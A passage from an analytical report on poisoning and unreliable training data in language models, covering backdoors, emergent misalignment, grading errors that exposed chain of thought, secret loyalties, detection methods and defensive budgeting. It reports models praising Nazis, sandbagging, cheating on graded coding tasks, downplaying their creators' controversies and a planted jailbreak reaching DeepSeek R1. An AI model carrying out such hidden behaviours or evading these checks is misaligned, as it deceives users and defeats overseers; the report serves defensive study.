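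Timing is another clue. A thousand new pages on an obscure subject in one week suggest a plan, although an earthquake or an election also produces bursts of honest pages. The date a crawler saved a page can also mislead. DFRLab links the growth in archived Pravda pages partly to the site's settings, which guide crawlers to its articles, and partly to Common Crawl's decision to visit more often.

Shared ownership is probably the most telling of these signs. About 40 of the Pravda sites use domain names that refer to regions of Ukraine, so they could pass for local news from many places. Danshyna reports that Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, traced the administration of the network to a single company in Russian-occupied Crimea. A rule that accepts claims repeated on many websites would count the network as 150 independent sources until someone discovered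 this connection, and as one source afterwards.

None of these methods has a measured detection rate for propaganda. A Reddit spokesperson told AdNews that recent improvements had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments, but nobody can tell whether that is most of them or very few without knowing how many the improvements missed.

Investigators find no such traces when many people honestly share a bias, because those people write in their own words, at different times, on sites with different owners. If nearly every source leans the same way, there is no unusual group to isolate, just as a shift in every record leaves no excess variance. Premise 4 is therefore right about one comparison: a coordinated campaign is easier to trace than an equally slanted opinion that people formed independently. But investigators are detecting organisation, which is only loosely related to intent. A charity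 that sends the same sincere text to all its branches will look coordinated, while one paid writer with one website will not.

### Whether slant is a defect

Flagging a page as slanted requires some idea of what an unslanted page would say, and people disagree about that. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that "non-biased information" was "never really a state of affairs", even with traditional search engines. The flyingpenguin blog post *State media control influences LLMs* (2026) objects that the criteria Waight and colleagues apply to Chinese propaganda also fit American stories about George Washington. On this view, a filter for slant mostly replaces one outlook with its builder's.

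Even the label "state-controlled" can change while the text stays the same. Li and colleagues took their labels from a database called State Media Monitor, which in 2025 reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. As a result, 58% of the American pages in their English collection count as controlled, whereas none would have under the previous year's labels. The overall trend depends less on the labels, since those from 2022 still give a rise from 33% to 82%.

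Their experiment with disputed territories raises the same difficulty. They let four models search state media before saying which country a territory belongs to, then checked the English answers against Wikipedia. Agreement fell in 8 of 16 settings and rose in 2. A fall counts as damage only if one accepts Wikipedia as the standard, and a government that claims the territory might not. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea had "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian ones wrote that Russia had annexed it. A fact-checker could confirm that control passed from Ukraine to Russia in 2014 but would still have to decide which verb is fair.

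Slant is arguably a defect because it affects users who cannot see it. Someone who asks about China's leaders in Chinese gets a more flattering answer than someone who asks in English, and neither knows that the language made a difference. Waight and colleagues warn that models can make a government's message look like objective text. Some slanted sources also make false claims. One of GDI's questions was about a Ukrainian village that Russian state media said Russia had captured, though GDI says Russia never captured it.

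Comparing a model's answers across languages avoids part of the dispute, because it shows whether the answers are consistent without anyone having to decide which is right. The cross-country pattern remained when Waight and colleagues used Chinese or Spanish instead of English as the comparison. But the test can't detect a bias that all the languages share. A developer could also pass it by translating every question into English first, which would give every user whatever slant the English data has.

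Removing slanted sources also removes text that a model could learn a language from. State media supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages that Li and colleagues examined and 6.8% of the Māori pages. More than half of the Uyghur state media pages come from controlled outlets, while all of the Māori ones come from independent broadcasters. A developer who excluded the controlled outlets would lose about a tenth of the Uyghur pages, and the model would probably become less fluent in Uyghur as well as less biased.

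## Whether the damage shows in the trained model

Premise 5 is that whatever gets past the filters shows up in the trained model. Before releasing a model, developers have it answer standard sets of questions, called benchmarks, and compare its scores with those of earlier models. Whether this exposes bad data depends mainly on how many of the model's answers the data affects.

### What an average score can reveal

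If a fault changes the model's answers on a share q of the test questions, the score can fall by at most q. Errors that make a model slightly worse at everything change many answers, so q is large and the score drops. A backdoor changes answers only when its trigger appears, and a benchmark will almost never contain the trigger, so q is close to zero. Small drops are also hard to detect. A model that answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a fall of one or two points could easily be luck.

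The effect of errors in training data is easy to see when there are enough of them. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers about code, finance, health or law, of which 10% to 90% were correct. Performance in each field fell steeply once more than half of the answers were wrong. The paper contradicts itself about smaller amounts of error. Its abstract says that wrong answers dramatically damage performance when they make up 10% to 25% of the data, but its results section calls the effect insignificant.

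Backdoors mostly have little effect on benchmark scores, as expected. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Average accuracy across four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the average for matching unpoisoned models. Scores on one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by up to 10%. They fell when the backdoor stopped the model from refusing harmful requests and rose when it made the model negative about something.

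Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders watch for such shifts. But they measured the shift against a model trained on the same data without the poisoned examples, and a defender who could make that comparison would already know which examples were poisoned. A rise in a model's truthfulness score is also unlikely to prompt a developer to investigate.

### Medical misinformation and unchanged scores

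Benchmarks can miss a fault that has no trigger if it concerns only one subject. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* in which Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a model's training data. That would be a million words in a corpus of 100 billion. Harmful responses to adversarial prompts increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

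NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, says in its summary of the study that medical models are susceptible because they depend on unverified internet data. That data includes sincere misinformation, which would have the same effect as identical text planted deliberately, and the same benchmarks would miss it. So premise 5 really depends on a contrast between broad and narrow faults, and either kind can be deliberate or accidental.

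Alber and colleagues caught harmful responses by checking the model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. The check found 91.9% of the unsafe responses, with a precision of 81.3%. A defender who uses it doesn't have to know what an attacker planted, or whether there was an attacker, because a false claim about a drug conflicts with the database whatever its origin. But the defender does have to decide in advance to check medical claims, and needs a trustworthy source of medical facts. The method can't be used on questions of judgment, such as whether a new dam is a good idea, because no comparable database could settle them.

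### When narrow errors spread

Honest-looking errors can also change a model in ways nobody would think to test. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered what they called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not produce the effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes.

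In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with wrong advice. They generated wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers, which a filter would be less likely to catch, caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonishly wrong ones.

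In these experiments, researchers deliberately had a model write wrong answers. Honest errors may do less harm. When Wang and colleagues used natural human-written data, broad misalignment appeared only if fine-tuning had made the model slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Thousands of answers that are all wrong may teach a model what kind of character to adopt in a way that mistakes scattered among good answers would not.

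Estimates of how much bad data it takes to damage a model differ widely. Most studies mix bad examples with good ones, but in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) also trained models on small amounts of bad advice alone.

| Study | Bad data and what surrounded it | When misalignment appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Wrong answers among correct ones | From 25% wrong answers (health) to 75% (code) |
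| Ouyang and colleagues | Wrong answers among correct ones | Noticeable only above 75% wrong answers, and never for code |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code among ordinary helpful chats | In under 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions, even with 90% insecure code |
| Paulo and colleagues | Bad career advice alone | 295 examples were enough, but 59 were not |

The studies used different models, judges and definitions of misalignment, so the table doesn't give a general threshold. It does suggest that mixing good data with the bad makes a large difference. A developer might conclude that a small batch of bad answers in a large dataset is harmless.

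Dubiński and colleagues show why that conclusion is unsafe. They asked their models the standard questions again, but told them to format the answers as Python code. With 20% insecure code in the training mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time and GPT-4.1 31% of the time. Some misalignment appeared even with 5% insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and matched the original model on TruthfulQA. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

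The good data had taught the models to behave badly only when a prompt resembled the bad data. In effect, each model had a backdoor triggered by a subject or a format, much like the natural backdoors in image classifiers. An attacker could cause this, but so could a contractor who supplied one bad batch of code. Dubiński and colleagues point out that bad examples in real training sets, whether accidental or planted, are usually diluted with good data in this way. Their results are the clearest counterexample to the idea that only planted faults stay hidden from tests.

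Further training can also remove the visible signs without removing the fault. Wang and colleagues report that training on 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, as measured by their standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The models could then pass the standard questions and still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues related to code.

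### Accidents at a leading developer

In the experiments above, researchers introduced the faults on purpose. Evidence about accidental faults at the largest developers is scarce, and the best documented cases involve errors in grading rather than in text. After the first stages of training, a model practises tasks while an automatic grader scores its attempts. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, so a wrong grade affects the model much as a wrong label does.

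Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Developers hope to read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If the grader also sees the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which would make the reasoning less useful as a warning. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes three cases in which Anthropic exposed the reasoning to the grader.

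| Models affected | Cause | Extent and discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Apparently unclear priorities about whether to avoid exposure | Anthropic and METR, an outside evaluator, later clarified what had happened |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Technical error | Under 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training; Anthropic noticed it and reported it in the model's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | A separate technical error | About 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview; unnoticed while it affected the two earlier models |

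Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, gives no dates of discovery and does not say what led Anthropic to the 8% error. It estimates that noticing the error in the earlier models should have taken a few hours, by reading 100 random samples of what the grader received. If 8% contained the reasoning, about eight of the 100 samples would too, and the chance of finding none would be 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the smaller error.

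This check examines the training process rather than the model, and it works only if the person reading the samples knows that the reasoning should not be there. The effect on the models is much less clear. One of the Redwood researchers suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but guesses that these accidents are not the main cause. Outsiders who know exactly what went wrong still can't tell how much difference it made. This counts against premise 5, that the fault would show up even to someone who didn't know about it.

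Other grading faults reward misbehaviour directly. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says it has renewed efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage misaligned behaviour. It also says that "reliably identifying the most concerning model behaviors during pre-release testing remains challenging". This admission is significant because the company knows what its own training tasks are supposed to reward.

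These cases show that an honest fault can affect a substantial part of training at a leading developer and persist across several models. They are weak evidence of how common such accidents are, because they all come from Anthropic, which is unusually open. Even Anthropic began publishing detailed alignment assessments only with the Claude 4 system card. A developer that looks less closely or publishes less would appear to have fewer faults.

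### Reconstructing the trigger

Since ordinary tests miss backdoors, researchers have developed other ways to examine a finished model. One is to search for the trigger itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs the model's weights but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. The scanner relies on three tendencies of backdoored models:

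- They memorise the poisoned examples especially well, and can be made to repeat fragments of them.
- When the trigger appears, they attend to it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and their output becomes much more predictable.
- They often respond to part of the trigger or to a slightly altered version, so a search need not find the exact phrase.

The scanner first extracts memorised text from the model and looks for fragments that stand out. It then scores each fragment by how strongly it produces the expected changes in attention and output, and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. This requires running the model but not training it further, which limits the computation needed.

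AI News reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) whose backdoor produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The clean sample is so small that a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. Backdoors with varied output are harder for the scanner. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six cases.

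The method also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised examples in their own backdoored model, but only one of 512 samples was relevant. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as part of a wider defence.

A simpler approach is to test many possible triggers. Hughes and colleagues assumed the defender knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but not what triggers it. They took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, and inserted each one into about 150 prompts. In 14 of 28 tests, the real trigger produced the behaviour more often than any other candidate. Three methods that construct a trigger by optimisation, rather than choosing one from a list, never found the real one.

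This is a favourable test, since the trigger was on the list and the researchers inserted it in the position used in training. Without knowing the trigger, a search for longer ones would be much larger. A list of 24,000 tokens gives 576 million ordered pairs, and testing each on 150 prompts would take more than 86 billion runs. One of the backdoors made the model negative about a particular public figure whenever that person came up. Its trigger was an ordinary topic, so no list of odd tokens would help find it.

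False alarms were a serious problem in some models. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens also produced the wrong answer, so the real trigger's top ranking was not evidence that it had been planted. In another model, the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the misleading candidates by measuring how each one affected the link between the model's parameters and its normal behaviour. Without such a test, most of the candidates found by this kind of search are false alarms.

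### Reading a model's internal activity

A second approach is to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. A probe is a simple formula, often a weighted sum of activations, that researchers fit to distinguish one internal state from another. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work in which probes detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random triggered prompt higher than a random ordinary one, so 50% is chance. The researchers fitted some of the probes to general pairs of contrasting prompts that contained no information about the trigger.

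An AUROC of 99% can still mean many false alarms when triggers are rare. If the scores for triggered and ordinary prompts follow bell curves of the same width, a probe with that AUROC catches about 83% of triggered prompts at a false alarm rate of 1%, but only about a third at a false alarm rate of one in 10,000. The probe also can't flag a trigger until the model receives a prompt containing it, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to certifying it beforehand.

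Researchers who know a backdoor's trigger can detect it from the model's internal features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, few of them active at once. Some of these features separated triggered prompts from others with near-perfect accuracy. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the change of language, so disabling them might leave the backdoor working.

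The same tool can reveal faulty data before the model's behaviour changes. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers. The feature most strongly connected with misalignment represents what they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training answers were wrong, while the models' responses to the standard questions showed no misalignment until at least 25% were. This is probably the best available warning of an honest data fault. But they found the feature by studying models they already knew to be misaligned, and other faults may not activate it.

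Comparing activations can also help when nobody is looking for a particular fault. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined models trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice. Mixing unrelated conversations into the training data weakened the traces of the bad advice but did not remove them. An automated investigator that could read the traces still did better than the strongest alternative. The comparison requires the model from before fine-tuning, which its developer would have but a later user might not.

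Haselhorst and colleagues need only some clean model for comparison, which can even come from a different family. Their method works as follows.

1. Run the suspect model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations.
2. Train the clean model to reproduce those activations.
3. Give both models a much broader range of prompts and measure how far their activations differ on each one.
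4. Have a person read the prompts with the largest differences and look for a common theme.

The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's behaviour on ordinary prompts, so it can't learn a hidden behaviour that those prompts never set off. The two models should therefore disagree when a prompt comes close to the trigger. The table shows how many standard deviations the triggering prompts were from the average for harmless prompts. About 5% of harmless prompts would exceed 1.645.

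| Hidden behaviour | Models tested | Standard deviations from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors | 8 | 7.0 to 205.1 |
| Deliberately poor test performance | 1 | 26.3 |
| Cheating on graded coding tasks | 1 | 22.5 |
| Possible censorship of Chinese political topics | 2 | 0.9 and 5.0 |

A real defender would not have the triggering prompts, so the method depends on related ones. One of the backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored 6.1, which would help an investigator find the trigger. A meaningless string of characters has no related prompts, so the method would be unlikely to find a trigger of that kind.

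The researchers sorted their test prompts into 518 groups, of which about 26 would pass the 5% mark by chance, so someone has to judge which high-scoring groups matter. The researchers also wrote a few of the groups to be close to the triggers, though they think any large collection would include prompts like these. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest commercial ones.

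The possible censorship is the case closest to slanted data, and it gave the weakest signal. Haselhorst and colleagues stress that the comparison cannot show whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately. They also note that the method misses faults that have no narrow trigger. If a model is wrong about ordinary subjects, the clean model learns the same mistakes from the ordinary prompts, so the difference between the two models disappears.

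Attackers who know how a model will be examined can sometimes make these methods less reliable, though often at some cost to the backdoor.

### Tracing behaviour back to the data

Once a developer has seen bad behaviour, training-data attribution can help to find its source. It estimates how much each training example contributed to the behaviour, and so offers a way to do what NIST calls poison forensics. Retraining the model without each example in turn would be far too expensive. Researchers instead use gradients, which describe how a small change in each parameter would affect some quantity. The usual estimate for one example is

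influence = −(∇φ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ,

where ∇φ is the gradient of the behaviour, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the model's loss on that example, and H describes how sharply the total loss curves as the parameters change. A cheaper version leaves out H and measures whether the two gradients point in similar directions.

Paulo and colleagues used these estimates to study emergent misalignment. A model trained on 5,900 examples of bad career advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples made little difference. Removing the fifth with the greatest estimated influence lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the least raised it to almost 55%. The estimates therefore carry some information about which examples matter, but no small group was responsible for the whole effect, so deleting a few examples would not have eliminated it.

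WildGuard, a ready-made classifier that checks text for harmful content, was better than the influence estimates at simply finding the bad examples. In a mixture of good and bad advice, it separated the two with an AUROC of 99.98%, compared with 92% for the influence estimates. It is also much easier to use, because it needs neither the trained model nor any example of the model's misbehaviour. However, the advice was recognisably unsafe, which gave WildGuard an advantage, and it would probably do much worse on poison that looks harmless.

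Attribution can also lead to data with nothing wrong with it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origins of the internal features behind emergent misalignment and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. These stories are a normal part of human writing, and a developer could hardly treat them all as poison. The bad advice used in fine-tuning seems to have strengthened something the model had already learned from such stories.

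### Which faults are visible without a suspicion

The methods differ most in what a defender must already have. The table lists what each method requires besides access to the model's weights, starting with the least demanding.

| Method | What else the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Nothing about the trigger or the behaviour |
| Matching activations with a clean model | A clean model and a broad set of prompts |
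| Probes | Contrasting prompts to fit the probe, and a triggered prompt for it to detect |
| The "toxic persona" feature | The model before fine-tuning, and earlier examples of the same kind of misalignment |
| Trying candidate triggers | The behaviour of concern, and a list that includes the trigger |
| Training-data attribution | The training data, and examples of the bad behaviour |

A developer with no specific suspicion can expect to notice a broad loss of ability, because ordinary benchmarks measure it. A backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed response is also fairly easy to detect, at least in the small and medium-sized models tested so far. Comparing the model with a clean one may reveal a hidden behaviour tied to a recognisable subject. This applies equally whether the behaviour was planted or learned from a bad batch of data, although researchers have tested these methods mostly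 on planted behaviours.

Narrow falsehoods are much harder to notice. A model that has learned one wrong fact about a drug will pass a general benchmark, so people will notice the error only if they ask about that drug and know the right answer. Widespread slant is even harder to notice. Direct questions exposed the faint biases in the Phantom Transfer experiments, but if the whole web shares a bias, any model used for comparison would probably have it too.

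## Which threat deserves more defensive spending at frontier scale

Detection rates alone aren't enough for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to decide how to divide a budget between poisoning and unreliable data. Spending more on filters would achieve nothing against a kind of poison that no available method can find. A common, easily caught error might justify hiring more reviewers, or it might need no more money because existing checks already find nearly every case.

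Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI models from tampering, consider consistent political bias fairly easy to find but harder to remove. Evaluators can find it by asking a model many questions about sensitive subjects. But developers struggle to trace it to particular examples among trillions of tokens, and later training may suppress only its obvious signs. If Banerjee and Aarne are right, a developer with a biased model needs better ways to correct it more than better ways to test it. Their claim that bias is fairly easy to find is most convincing for subjects that evaluators think to ask about.

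### A simple model of the choice

For either threat, the expected loss in a year is

L = N × m × h,

where N is the number of serious incidents, m is the chance that an incident escapes detection and correction, and h is the average harm when it does. Defensive spending mostly lowers m. If another million dollars would lower m by Δm, it would save N × Δm × h a year. The developer should spend the money wherever that saving is largest, even if the other threat has the larger total loss.

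All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Poisoning | Unreliable data |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents a year (N) | 0.2 | 50 |
| Chance of escape (m) | 80% | 40% |
| Harm from each escape (h) | $500 million | $5 million |
| Expected loss a year (L) | $80 million | $100 million |
| Chance of escape after spending another $1 million | 76% | 39% |
| Saving a year | $4 million | $2.5 million |

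On these assumptions, the next $1 million should go to defending against poisoning, although unreliable data does more damage overall. But if attackers make a serious attempt every ten years instead of every five, spending the money on poisoning defenses saves only $2 million, and it should go to reducing unreliable data instead. The two options save the same amount at one attempt every eight years. The money should also go to reducing unreliable data if a successful attack does $300 million of harm instead of $500 million, or if the extra $1 million lowers the chance that an attack escapes detection only to 78%.

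Nobody knows the real values for poisoning anywhere near that precisely, so the model can't settle the question. It treats one loss of $500 million as equal to a hundred losses of $5 million, but a company that couldn't survive the single large loss would pay extra to avoid it. The model also ignores the fact that attackers, unlike honest errors, respond to defences. Better protection might discourage an attack, or it might send the attacker to a less careful developer, which would help the company that paid for the protection but not the public.

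### The case for spending on poisoning

An attacker can plant a simple backdoor with a few hundred documents and aim for the most damaging behaviour available, whereas a typing error may affect an important fact or a trivial one. AI agents that write and run code make poisoning a greater concern. *Trained to betray*, from research at Microsoft by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), describes how poisoned datasets, or poisoned saved copies of a model, can lead such agents to run malicious code.

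Banerjee and Aarne imagine an attack in 2028 in which a popular coding agent adds subtle security flaws only to American software. The flaws are rare enough to pass for the usual mistakes in AI-written code, and nobody discovers the attack for nine months. By then, nobody can tell which code written in that time is safe. In a case like this, h could be far larger for poisoning than for an ordinary mistake, because many organisations use the same model and the damage accumulates until somebody notices.

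Ordinary product testing may not reveal a backdoor. The one that Hu and colleagues planted in computer agents did not activate on ordinary requests, according to 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

The most serious version of the threat is a secret loyalty, in which someone has deliberately made a model serve a particular actor's interests without telling the people who operate, check or use it. That actor, called the principal, could be a foreign government, a corporation or an executive at the company that built the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) argues that AI researchers should make secret loyalties a priority.

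*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies these loyalties on two scales. One is how often the loyalty is active, from only after a password to whenever the model detects an opportunity. The other is how much discretion the model has, from producing one fixed output to using its own judgement. A loyalty at the narrow end of both scales is an ordinary backdoor. A loyalty at the broad end of both has no trigger phrase to reconstruct and no fixed response to look for, so a tool like Microsoft's backdoor scanner would have little to detect.

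The summary illustrates what such behaviour might look like with xAI's Grok 4, which in July 2025 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If so, it was an honest fault rather than a secret loyalty, though users would have received the same answers either way.

The summary finds gaps in four kinds of defence:

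- People who read the training data can miss traits carried by innocent-looking examples, or an attack split between two stages of training.
- People who question the model have to guess whom it might favour, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.
- Researchers who study its internal activity have to distinguish loyalty to a famous person from ordinary knowledge about that person.
- Software that monitors the model in use may itself be compromised. One experiment needed only 32 poisoned fine-tuning examples to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier.

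One weakness of a secret loyalty is that it must favour somebody. Evaluators can list the likely principals and compare how the model treats each with how it treats similar people or organisations. Kwon and colleagues see this as a reason to think the problem is manageable. The comparison would also expose an accidental bias such as Grok's.

Much of this case concerns future harm. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests that such attacks could become catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research, because a disloyal model could then tamper with its successors. Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of early 2026 lacked the ability to scheme for an attacker, and doubted that poisoned web text could instil such a precise goal. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers behind the 250-document result said the gibberish backdoor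 they tested was unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models.

If broad loyalties require access to a company's own training process, filtering web text would do little to prevent them. The money would be better spent controlling what employees and suppliers can change.

### The case for spending on unreliable data

Every large corpus contains errors, outdated facts and slant, so there is no need to estimate whether unreliable data will turn up. A backdoor affects only people whose requests contain the trigger, whereas a wrong fact can affect anyone who asks about the subject. If a popular model answers a billion questions a day and bad data spoils one answer in 10,000, users get 100,000 bad answers a day. The total cost to users would be about $3.7 million a year if each bad answer cost 10 cents on average, or $365 million if each cost $10. The case for more spending therefore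 depends heavily on the average harm from a bad answer, which is very hard to measure.

The evidence of effects on real products is also stronger for unreliable data. It includes the apparent influence of state media on commercial models and the accidental grading errors at Anthropic. No comparable evidence links a planted backdoor to harm among users of a leading product.

Spending on fixing honest faults can also make attacks harder. A developer who corrects the data that caused a natural backdoor removes a weakness attackers could exploit. A supplier who sends careless work may also protect its data poorly against tampering.

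Many honest errors do little damage. Correct examples usually outweigh scattered mistakes, and users complain about obvious wrong answers, which helps the developer find errors after release for free. The strongest candidates for more spending are therefore errors that many sources share and errors on subjects where few users could recognise a wrong answer.

### Whether developers already pay for quality

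Developers have a commercial reason to remove bad data, because cleaner data raises benchmark scores and customers compare those scores. They tend to keep paying for quality until further improvement no longer covers its cost. A backdoor barely affects the scores, so developers have little commercial reason to pay for finding one.

Banerjee and Aarne make a similar argument about information security, which traditionally aims to keep secrets, prevent tampering and keep systems running. Outages lose revenue immediately, so companies already work hard to prevent them. They think tampering gets too little attention, although they acknowledge that companies also have reputations to protect.

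This argument is a reason to expect a small Δm for unreliable data, since developers have probably made the cheapest improvements already. In the invented example, the extra million therefore lowers the chance of escape by only one percentage point. But the argument applies only to errors that lower a score or annoy a customer.

Errors in training data about rare topics often don't change the developer's benchmark scores, even though the model could badly misinform patients with a rare disease as a result.

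Slant can be worse, because correcting it may cost the developer money. People may prefer a product that shares their views, and a company may benefit from a model that flatters it. Finke and Casper (2026) found in *Corporate Loyalty* that some AI systems play down controversies about their own creators more than other controversies. The company gains little by fixing this behaviour, whether it comes from the training data or from a later choice by the developer.

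Companies also have less reason to prevent harm that falls on other people. If a poisoned coding agent weakens a hospital's software, patients and the hospital may bear most of the harm. The developer will then use too low a value of h in its own budget, as it will for a slanted answer that influences an election. The incentive argument is therefore a good reason to spend more on poisoning than on general data quality, but not to spend more on it than on slant or rare topics.

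### What is known about real attacks

Publicly documented attacks on frontier models are rare, and Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) also describe well-documented cases as few. Their paper, *Poison in the Pipeline*, gives a first-hand account of the best-known case, in which planted text reached a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the model was DeepSeek R1, the text was in public code repositories, and it let users bypass the model's safety rules. DeepSeek has not published its training data, so outsiders have to rely mainly on the model's behaviour and the word of the people who planted the text.

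Better measurements exist for the protest tools aimed at AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found their output in Common Crawl. Between January and June 2026, the archive stored 564 distinct documents from three sites. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, and the rest came from tarpits, which waste a crawler's time with endless generated pages. An earlier tarpit page had also reached FineWeb, a published training dataset.

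The tools' own developers ran all three sites, and the archive had no record of the one independently run Poison Fountain site that the researchers checked. Fourteen documents are also far fewer than a simple backdoor needs. Poison Fountain's code could still get into a dataset by another route. About two thirds of the samples that the researchers checked by hand had defects, but a public code filter accepted 93.6% of the code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. The study shows that outsiders' material can reach training data, but it doesn't show that any model became worse.

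Recent reports add little evidence of successful attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven areas of misuse, none of which is training-data poisoning. This omission is weak evidence because the report is about people who misuse Claude, not people who tamper with its training. The security company Vectra AI says in *Data poisoning* that it found no figure for how often poisoning happens in the survey and analyst sources it checked. Anand's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (December 4, 2026) introduces the danger with the 250-document experiment rather than an attack on a working product. As of early December 2026, no public report had confirmed that an outsider had harmed the users of a frontier model by poisoning its training data.

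The current lack of confirmed cases would be stronger evidence that attacks are rare if developers were likely to notice them. Suppose developers have released 50 frontier models, each with a one-in-five chance of being poisoned, and would notice one poisoned model in ten. The chance of discovering an attack on any given model is then 2%, and the chance of discovering none across all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. There could therefore be no confirmed cases even if attacks were very common.

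Estimates of how often deliberate poisoning happens depend on who has a motive. Banerjee and Aarne consider governments the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely. They largely discount criminals, because ransomware and theft pay better. That may underestimate commercial motives. Peptide sellers spammed Reddit to influence chatbots and sell their product, and planting favourable claims takes much less skill than planting a backdoor.

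### Which defences serve both threats

The table compares the main defences. None covers every kind of poison or every kind of honest error.

| Defence | Effect on poisoning | Effect on unreliable data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of where data came from | Help to find related poison once someone discovers one example | Help to find related errors in the same way | Low for web addresses and dates, very high for a full training history |
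| A limit on text from any one source | Restricts an attacker with one site, but not one who uses many | Reduces the influence of one slanted outlet, but not of a shared bias | Lost text, especially in languages with few sources |
| Trusted data in late training | Weakens some planted preferences, but some backdoors survive | Can correct known faults, but may leave others hidden | Careful checking of suppliers and examples |
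| Rewriting | Removes most gibberish, but keeps most planted claims | Tidies garbled text, but keeps false statements | Computing |
| Quality filters | Catch some crude poison by accident | Remove badly formed text, but few well-written falsehoods | Lost text that is good but unusual |
| Filters designed for poison | Work well on some known attacks and fail on others | Catch little, and can make label errors more common | False alarms |
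| Tests of the finished model | Find some backdoors, mostly with access to the model's weights | Find broad faults, and narrow ones if someone asks the right question | Computing and expert time |
| Access controls and signed files | Make tampering by insiders and intruders harder | Mostly prevent accidental changes to files | Slower work |

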